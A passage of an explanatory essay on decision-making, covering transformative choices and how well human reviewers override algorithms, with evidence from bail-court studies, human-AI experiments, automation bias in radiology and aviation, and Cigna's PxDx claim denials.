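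Chang limits commitment to cases where the other reasons have run out, so people can't use it to justify any choice they like. The nurse, for example, can't make a plainly worse job the right one by committing to it. Commitment also protects her from losing money by switching jobs. Without it, she might give up the ward with the raise for furniture making, since neither is better, and later give up furniture making for the ward without the raise. Each step looks permissible, but she ends up $500 a year worse off than if she had never switched.

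### Choices that change what a person values

The model assumed that the nurse's scores for each life stay the same whichever she chooses. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences break this assumption. Her best-known example is having a first child. A woman who has never been a parent can't know what it will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about most. Paul concludes that she can't make the choice rationally in the usual way, by imagining each future and judging how much she would value it. She could instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become.

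One reply is that she can learn from other people, as we do with food we have never tasted. Suppose that 70% of women much like her end up rating parenthood at 9 and 30% at 3, and that she rates her present life at 6. The expected value of having a child is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2, so parenthood scores higher than her present life, even though she can't imagine being a parent. Paul objects that a person who follows such figures over her own view of her future no longer makes the choice her own. This is a serious loss, but using evidence about other mothers does not seem irrational. The stronger objection is that the figures may not apply to her, just as questionnaires in the speed-dating study showed who was generally popular but not whom Laura would like.

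The change in values is harder to deal with. By her present values, she might rate life with a child at 4 and life without one at 7. By the values she would have as a mother, she might rate them at 9 and 5. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who defends the use of decision theory here, proposes weighting the values of one's present and future selves. If the mother's values get weight a and her present values get 1 − a, having a child scores 4 + 5a and not having one scores 7 − 2a. Having a child scores higher when a is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

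She can therefore rank the options once she has decided how much her future values should count and assumed that a point means the same to her present and future selves. She can't get that weight from a survey of parents. If nearly all of them say they are glad they had children, this may show that parenthood is good, or that it changes people into the kind who are glad of it. In Levitt's published version, people who got heads were more likely to say later that they had decided correctly and would do the same again, but here too a big change may alter the standards by which people judge it.

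Most personal choices don't change what someone values. Moving to a flat across town is unlikely to, so a list of rents and train times may be all someone needs to decide.

### Handing the choice to an algorithm

Levitt suggests that some people used the coin to avoid regret, since we tend to regret decisions under our control. But they could still ignore the coin, and many did. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, studied when people are willing to give up the final decision.

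In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their income and chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each promised a return of either 3% or 21%, and either gave advice or invested the money automatically. Participants marked their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). In the second experiment, 210 people had £1 of real money to invest, and in the third, another 210 imagined a dating service whose matches were 75% or 95% accurate.

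| Choice | Average preference for the algorithm when its benefit was low → high | Average preference for the algorithm when it took → left the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.57 → 4.97 | 3.49 → 3.99 |
| Investment of £1 | 3.07 → 5.11 | No detectable effect |
| Imagined date | 2.89 → 4.19 | 2.66 → 4.36 |

When choosing investments, people mostly went by the financial return and showed no general dislike of algorithms. When choosing dates, participants cared more about keeping the final say than about accuracy, and they leaned slightly towards the human expert when the expert and the algorithm offered the same control.

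Accuracy may look less important than profit partly because the researchers varied it less. They compared 75% accuracy with 95%, but a 3% return with one of 21%, which is seven times as good. This difference doesn't explain why the effect of control rose from half a point to 1.7 points. But people who could lose only £1 had little reason to care about control, and those who imagined a date had nothing at stake. The dating experiment also offered a level of accuracy that Joel and colleagues give no reason to expect, so people who insist on choosing their own dates may be giving up very little.

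A chatbot can play either role. If the nurse asks it whether to resign, she keeps the final say, but the answer depends on her account of the ward and on weights that the chatbot may never state. She could instead ask it to list what each career offers and calculate how much weight she would have to give security for the ward to score higher, which is 0.56 in the example above. She can then compare that figure with her own priorities. If she can't tell whether she would give security more or less weight than that, she can try a week in the workshop before she gives notice.

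## When does overriding the algorithm improve the decision?

A nurse can ignore a chatbot's answer, and many judges, recruiters and loan officers can overrule an algorithm's score. In a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error are equally bad, their overrides improve the results only if the algorithm was wrong in more than half of the cases they change, because each override either corrects an error or introduces one.

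### How well must a reviewer choose?

Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 cases and gets 800 right, and a reviewer then overrides 100 of its decisions. If she picks them at random, about 20 will have been wrong and about 80 right. She corrects the 20 but adds 80 new errors, so the number of correct decisions falls to about 740. If she chooses better, and 60 of the 100 were wrong, she corrects 60 and adds 40 errors, so the number rises to 820.

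A reviewer can therefore be wrong in 40% of her overrides and still be worth having. But the algorithm's correct decisions outnumber its mistakes by four to one, so she has to be more than four times as likely to override a mistake as a correct decision. In symbols, overrides help when

h/f > a/(1 − a)

where a is the share of cases the algorithm gets right, h is the share of its mistakes that she overrides and f is the share of its correct decisions that she overrides. The good reviewer caught 60 of 200 mistakes (30%) and spoiled 40 of 800 correct decisions (5%), a ratio of six.

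Now suppose the office buys a better algorithm, which gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and the reviewer's skill stays the same. She corrects 30% of the 50 mistakes, which is 15, and wrongly overrides 5% of the 950 correct decisions, which is about 48. To improve the results overall, her rate of correcting mistakes must now be more than 19 times her rate of overriding correct decisions, up from four times. Her overrides used to add 20 correct decisions and now remove about 33. The office should therefore check whether its reviewers still help each time it improves the algorithm.

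Errors are seldom equally bad, though. A bail judge might think that jailing someone needlessly is three times as bad as releasing someone who then misses a court date. She should then release any defendant whose chance of missing court is below 75%. If she releases people the algorithm recommends jailing, her overrides are worthwhile as long as more than a quarter of those people turn up. If she jails people it recommends releasing, more than three-quarters of them must be people who would have missed court.

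### Meehl's broken leg

The best reason to override an algorithm is a decisive fact that it doesn't account for. Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians with formulas, gave the example of predicting whether a man will go to the cinema. A formula based on his habits may predict that he almost certainly will, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Too few people in the data had a broken leg for the formula to give the injury any weight, but anyone can verify it, and it makes the trip very unlikely.

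Suppose a defendant at a bail hearing has a high risk score because he missed three court dates last year, and the judge learns that he was in hospital each time. The score counts the absences but not the reason for them, so she has good grounds to discount it. Suppose instead that she notices he has no telephone number. This justifies an override only if people without one miss more hearings than their scores predict, even though it may seem just as relevant because the court can't ring to remind him.

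Facts like the missing telephone number are much easier to find than broken legs. Almost every file contains something unusual, and a reviewer who acts on every oddity will override the algorithm more or less at random. If a fact turns up often and predicts the outcome, the office can add it to the algorithm's input, which leaves fewer good reasons for overrides.

### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how well judges choose their overrides, using 37,855 bail cases from a large American city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the city's 62 judges had to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. An algorithm built for the city added up points for facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. Judges could overrule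 it for any reason. They released 54% of the people it would have jailed and jailed 12% of those it would have released.

A cautious judge may see little misconduct because she releases few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 85 with the lowest risk scores. Since the number released is the same, any difference in misconduct reflects whom the judge released.

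Accounting for the people in jail was harder, because nobody could observe what they would have done if released. The judges' rota helped because it assigned cases almost at random, as the disability offices did with their claims. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their results show roughly how that whole group behaves on release. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers used the trend across judges to estimate the results of a hypothetical judge who did.

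The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than a rule that released defendants at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the abstract of the later journal version. With 62 judges, 10% is about six people, and the margin of error runs from almost none to about a fifth of the judges.

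About 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, but only an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if the court had released everyone. Since the court released 83% of defendants, these figures, taken at face value, imply that about 9% of the people it jailed would have committed misconduct if released. On average, then, the judges jailed safer people than they released.

That conclusion depends on extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone. When Angelova and colleagues extended the trend only as far as the most lenient real judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. By the same estimates, releasing everyone would lower the rate of misconduct among released defendants, but because more people would be free, the number committing misconduct would rise from about 13 to 15 for every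 100 arrested.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. They used a lenient cutoff, placing judges in the stronger group if their estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Even so, the stronger group reduced misconduct by 1.5 points on average compared with the algorithm, while the weaker group increased it by 3.5 points.

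The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. But the stronger judges did better than the model trained to imitate them, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the difference came from how the judges used information the algorithm didn't have.

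The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict it. They overreacted to shocking cases too. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a crime such as homicide while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger ones to mental health, addiction and financial resources.

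A court could not have picked out the stronger judges from their CVs. Years of experience, gender and political party made no detectable difference, though former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. Past performance was more informative, since judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too.

The stronger judges may have done better partly because of the conditions they set for the people they released. They ordered supervision 13 percentage points more often than the weaker judges and drug or alcohol conditions 9 points more often, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will seem better at predicting misconduct than she is. In that case, a court could gain more by giving judges better options than by telling them whom to release.

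The city's judges also had little opportunity to discover unusual, decisive facts that the algorithm didn't account for. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, generally lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. The study is strong evidence against overrides based on a few extra lines in a file, but weaker evidence against overrides by a judge who has half an hour to ask a defendant why he missed court.

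### A randomised trial in Dane County

Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. They randomly decided whether the judge at a defendant's first hearing would see the Public Safety Assessment, the risk tool that Wang and colleagues criticised for using data from elsewhere. The tool scores defendants on their age and criminal history, and a separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge could impose cash bail or give the defendant a signature bond, which allows release without payment.

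Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from the trial. They counted it as an error if the judge imposed bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or gave a signature bond to someone who went on to offend or miss court. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate.

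Nobody can directly observe the first kind of error, needless bail, but random assignment lets researchers measure how much it changes. Suppose that 70 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Because the hearings were split at random, this number should be the same in both halves of the trial. If the judge gives signature bonds to 55 of these people without the tool and to 58 with it, needless bail must have fallen by three. Researchers can calculate this change from the 55 and the 58, which they observe, without knowing the 70.

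The researchers also estimated how the tool would have done alone. It never decided a hearing by itself in the trial, so they could calculate only a range for its error rate, but the range was enough to show that it would have done worse than the judge. This was mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results of comparing hearings with and without the tool. The tool changed decisions modestly. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, the share who got signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of defendants committed new crimes when the judge had the tool and 27% when the judge didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The tool also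 had no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The finding that the tool alone was worse than the judge is still based on the interim data.

### Why did the judge beat the algorithm there?

| | Large American city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release or jail | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Algorithm | Built and updated for the city | National tool |
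| How the studies compared judge and algorithm | At the same release rate | At the tool's own threshold |
| What counted against a decision-maker | Misconduct by released defendants | Misconduct and needless bail |
| Which did better | Algorithm, against 90% of judges | Judge |

Much of the disagreement may come from the thresholds. In an earlier version by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), the tool recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25%, with or without the tool's advice. When the two disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient.

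Under the rule for overrides, if both errors count equally, this kind of leniency helps whenever fewer than half of the people concerned would have offended. Only about 27% of defendants committed new crimes, so a judge who changed bail recommendations to signature bonds would often be right without any special insight. In the city study, leniency alone could not make judges look better than the algorithm, because Angelova and colleagues compared them with an algorithm that released just as many people.

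Both findings could be true of the same court. A tool might rank defendants better than the judge and still recommend bail too often. Limiting the judge's overrides would then do harm unless the court also raised the tool's threshold. A court should limit overrides if its threshold is well placed and its judges rank defendants badly.

The quality of the tool also matters. In Dane County, people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores, so following the tool closely could not have helped much. Griffin and colleagues suggest this as one reason the trial found no effect. The other reason they suggest is that bail changed few defendants' behavior. They estimate that only about 5% would behave well with bail and badly without it, so even perfect advice about bail would not have changed what the other 95% did.

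Finally, Griffin and colleagues report averages for the whole court, and the city study shows that averages can hide large differences. If a few Dane County judges used the tool well and others used it badly, their effects could have cancelled out.

### Other courts and other aims

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk tools in criminal courts and find mixed results on whether judges or algorithms predict better. In one study they describe, Kleinberg and co-authors found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. The algorithm had an advantage because it applied the same standard to everyone. In simulations, its decisions reduced either crime by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

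Rambachan reanalysed the same data without assuming what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction errors. Letting an algorithm decide only where those errors occurred improved the results. Whether replacing all of the judges' decisions improved them depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

Overrides are harder to assess when judges may pursue several aims. In Virginia, an algorithm advised judges on which offenders could avoid prison, and Stevenson and Doleac found that whether judges followed its advice depended partly on the offender's age, marital status, employment and race. A judge who spares a young offender prison may be making a poor forecast, or may think that prison would do a young person more harm. We can't tell whether such an override improves the decision until someone decides what counts as a wrong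 sentence. The racial pattern is harder to defend, since black offenders received longer sentences.

### Hiring and medicine

A hiring manager who interviews candidates has more chance than a bail judge to notice something that isn't on file. Even so, according to Angelova and colleagues' summary of a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, managers who overrode a hiring algorithm more often made worse hires. We would expect the opposite if these managers had mostly been acting on relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. But an employer still can't assume that a manager who seldom overrides judges candidates well, since the stronger and weaker bail judges overrode about equally often.

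The medical studies that Angelova and colleagues cite are more mixed. Abaluck and co-authors found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification, and that many doctors did no better than chance. But Finkelstein and co-authors found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't apply. Agarwal and co-authors found that an algorithm's predictions made radiologists' decisions more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

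Human involvement can also make candidate selection fairer, as it did at the Danish job portal Jobindex. Kaya and Bogers compared the gender balance of the candidates whom recruiters and software selected for 58,765 vacancies between 2023 and 2025. They measured fairness by whether qualified women and men had the same chance of selection. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the software did, but the fairest lists came from recruiters who first looked through the software's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

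This does not show that the combined lists contained better candidates, because Jobindex doesn't know who got the job. Recruiters also chose whether to use the suggestions for each vacancy, rather than being assigned at random. Their choice often depended on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked, so the fairest lists may partly reflect the kinds of jobs involved. The study is encouraging about fairness in one company, but it doesn't show whether overrides improve the quality of hires.

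### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Tasks ranged from spotting fake reviews to medical diagnosis. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

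Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely scores typically vary. People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding a person to a good AI therefore often didn't help, although adding an AI to a human process usually did.

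The result depended mostly on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks, which makes the contrast easy to see:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
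|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

When identifying birds, the AI alone made 27 mistakes in every 100 cases and people working with it made 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of its mistakes. With hotel reviews, people introduced four more mistakes than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little idea which of the AI's answers to reject.

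This explanation fits the override condition, but it doesn't always hold. A person who is worse than the AI overall can still improve its decisions if she intervenes only when she has found a "broken leg", a decisive fact the AI doesn't have. Most of the experiments gave people little chance to do this, because they had people answer every case. Only three divided a task between the AI and the person in advance. Their combined result was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rule out chance.

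People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose from fixed options (g = −0.27), as in a bail or loan decision. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

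All of these experiments are at least three years old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the averages are a poor guide to how today's systems would perform. If the pattern still holds, better AI will increase the number of tasks in which a reviewer does harm, unless reviewers become much more selective. The comparison is demanding, because an office often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. The experiments also measured only performance, so they leave out other reasons for wanting a person to decide.

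### Do people need to find out when they were wrong?

The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers that reported these experiments. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right, so they couldn't learn which of the AI's answers to distrust.

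Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in the rest they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation may help people only if they can check how often the explained answer is right.

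This evidence is tentative. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, and several estimates are compatible with no effect. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar pattern in experiments on predicting crime. Ordinary people predicted fairly well when they were told the correct answer straight away, and considerably worse in studies that didn't tell them.

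Bail judges get much poorer feedback than the participants in those experiments. A judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether he would have behaved well if released. And when a defendant is arrested for a violent crime while on release, a different judge usually hears the new case.

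## Why do human reviewers miss errors, and what helps?

Poor feedback helps explain why bail judges override the wrong decisions, but a reviewer can also miss an error because she never looks for one. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the output without consulting easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, she knows about the evidence and follows the output anyway. A loan officer shows weak automation bias if he confirms the refusal of the baker's loan without opening her business plan. The bias is strong if he reads about her hotel contract, thinks she could repay, and still confirms the refusal because he trusts the score more than his own judgment.

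### Pilots and radiologists

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Pilots make omission errors when they miss a problem because no alarm pointed it out, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine. In an experiment reported in *Automation*, people handled the same events with and without an automated aid. The aid caused omission errors but slightly improved performance on the other events, so removing it would have replaced some mistakes with others.

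Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems and to follow wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of following wrong instructions (commission errors) but not errors of missing problems (omission errors). One likely reason is that trained people can question an instruction they see, but have nothing to question when an alarm fails to sound. In an insurance office, such training might help a reviewer question a false fraud alert but not notice a fraud the software had missed.

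In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system, though no such system existed. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong.

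Part of that gap arises because correct suggestions helped readers, as the figures compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, avoids this problem because its nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as a possible aneurysm, a bulge that can burst.

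| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right → wrong suggestion | Harmless scans rated unremarkable, no AI → false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experienced readers resisted bad advice better in both studies. But an employer can't rely on seniority alone, because each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings, and even the most experienced mammogram readers were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

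### Judging before seeing the answer

An office can hide the algorithm's output until the reviewer has recorded her own view. This counters weak automation bias because she has to look at the evidence first. She may still change her view to match the output once she sees it.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents, who are doctors still in training, read mammograms and then reconsidered them after seeing an AI's output. Some who changed an image's category said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they may have become surer without looking at the image again.

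This procedure also leaves a record of both answers, so a supervisor can later check whether the changes were improvements. But it takes time. Suppose a full assessment takes ten minutes and checking a finished recommendation takes three. In a 400-minute workday, a reviewer could assess 40 cases from scratch or check 133 recommendations. If she assesses every case first, the office loses most of the time it hoped to save.

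A quicker option is a prompt that makes the reviewer think, such as requiring her to enter the strongest fact against the recommendation before she can accept it. At 30 seconds a case, this would add just over an hour to the 133 checks. But a hurried reviewer could enter the same words every time, so someone would have to read a sample of her answers.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

None of this helps if the reviewer has no time to think. In 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. According to company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

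Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the company accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a company doctor to be denied. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. One former doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds. Another doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

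One patient, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a lack of vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay because the test wasn't "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second company doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer finally found the test justified, seven months after he took it. The second doctor's mistake shows that looking at a file doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. Few patients get even that second look, as Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

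Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and nobody loses care, since the reviews take place after treatment. In court, the company argued that the lawsuits rested on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

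### Where the Cigna case stands

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed on 31 March 2025. Courthouse News reports that he dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs whose cases, according to Cigna, the algorithm hadn't evaluated. At that stage, a judge decides only whether a complaint is plausible, not whether it is true. Bloomberg Government adds that patients can find it hard to prove that an algorithm handled their insurance claim.

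The docket in Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al* lists an order of dismissal on 13 August 2026, but the case continued. Eleven days later, the two sides agreed on new deadlines in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and they were coordinating witness interviews with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut.

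*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. Under the proposed timetable, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

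### What would a caseload limit change?

A limit on how many cases each reviewer handles would rule out one-second reviews. The staff needed is

reviewers = cases × time per case ÷ time available per reviewer

Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken Cigna's doctors 25,000 hours. A full-time doctor works about 340 hours in two months, so the company would have needed about 74 doctors doing nothing else.

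Cigna might instead have paid more of the claims. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had paid many small bills. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each denial had required a $200 review, paying for the tests would have cost less.

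A caseload limit could therefore protect patients even if reviewers never caught an error, because it would make denying small claims unprofitable. The insurer would also pay for some useless tests, which would make insurance more expensive for everyone. And a limit wouldn't ensure that doctors use the time it gives them, since a doctor with five minutes for each claim could still sign it after one second.

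Checking everything isn't necessarily a good use of reviewers' time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. These were their impressions of a short exercise, and they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

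Faas and colleagues also cite four conditions that Sterz and co-authors set for effective oversight. A reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, control her own conduct (not be exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors could not meet the second condition because they never saw the records.

### Who gets the blame?

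A reviewer's motivation depends partly on what happens to her if a decision goes wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges in Kentucky, who had access to an algorithm's estimate of each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation that judges not require money for the release of defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same.

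The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though they already had the risk level it was based on. Albright compared defendants at low or moderate risk with those at high risk, for whom there was no new recommendation. Lenient decisions for the low and moderate group rose by about 50%.

Some of that increase may have come from judges who had been ignoring the risk level, because the policy also told them to consider it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases, based on decisions near the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. After accounting for the rest, she concluded that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

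As a further check, she looked at people charged with minor offences who had none of the algorithm's risk factors. A judge can easily see that these people are low risk without the algorithm, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can share responsibility with whoever designed it. The results fit this explanation, but she didn't observe anyone being blamed. Judges might also have read the policy as a sign of what the court system wanted from them.

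The judges' response wasn't necessarily a mistake. A judge may face public anger over a release that goes wrong but seldom over needless detention, so some protection from blame could correct an excess of caution. But wrong advice may influence judges in the same way. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which found that when officials miscalculated the recommended sentence, the error still influenced the sentence the judge gave.

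### Advice that is costly to reject

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe this pressure with a mathematical model. Suppose an algorithm recommends jail. Let n be the cost of jailing someone needlessly, m the cost of releasing someone who then misses court, and b the extra cost to the judge if she made that release against advice. She will release the defendant if she puts his chance of missing court below

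n/(n + m + b)

For the judge who thinks needless jail is three times as bad as a missed court date, n is 3 and m is 1. If she fears no blame, b is 0 and she releases anyone whose risk is below 75%. If blame would make a missed court date twice as bad for her, b is 1 and she releases only people whose risk is below 60%.

Suppose the score recommends jail, but the defendant explains that he missed his earlier hearings because he was in hospital. After hearing this, the judge puts his risk at 70%. She would release him if she considered only the consequences for him and the public. But she follows the recommendation and sends him to jail, so the relevant private information she found does not change the outcome.

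McLaughlin and Spiess propose two changes to the algorithm. If people are afraid to reject a cautious recommendation, the algorithm should make it less often. The algorithm could also give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The judge would lose some information but could act on what she knows without going against a recommendation. In the model, this can lead to better decisions, though we can't learn from a model how large b is in a real court.

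An institution could also reduce b directly, for example by promising not to punish a reviewer for a reasoned override that turns out badly. To do this fairly, it would have to judge her on what she knew at the time.

### Bonuses, targets and accountability

Staff who handle loan applications face similar pressures. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany, ten of whom worked for lenders. How a bank rewards its staff and treats their mistakes affects whether they depart from the computer's recommendation. A bonus based on the amount lent gives a loan officer a reason to question refusals, while fear of serious consequences for a single bad loan gives him a reason to accept them. The interviews show how such incentives can work but not how many decisions they change.

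Some employers reportedly reward staff simply for agreeing with an algorithm. The American company naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth, uses an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, that margin is less than five hours. An employee who discovers that a patient needs another week therefore has little reason to say so. The newsletter is critical of insurers, and the lawsuit it describes is still unresolved.

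Telling reviewers that they are responsible for accuracy may not be enough to prevent errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Attempts to make the pilots more accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. Pilots also tended to remember seeing warning signs that had not been there, so an office should be cautious about using a reviewer's memory as evidence of what she checked.

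### Learning where the algorithm fails

A careful reviewer still needs to know which mistakes to look for. Experiments reanalysed by Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback may help. In three that had records of every answer, participants gradually learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, but only if they had useful clues to learn from.

So a loan officer needs to discover what the algorithm's mistaken refusals had in common, such as a recent contract that the credit record didn't show. Telling him that 5% of the refusals were mistakes isn't enough. If the mistakes had nothing in common that he could see, feedback wouldn't help him find the next one.

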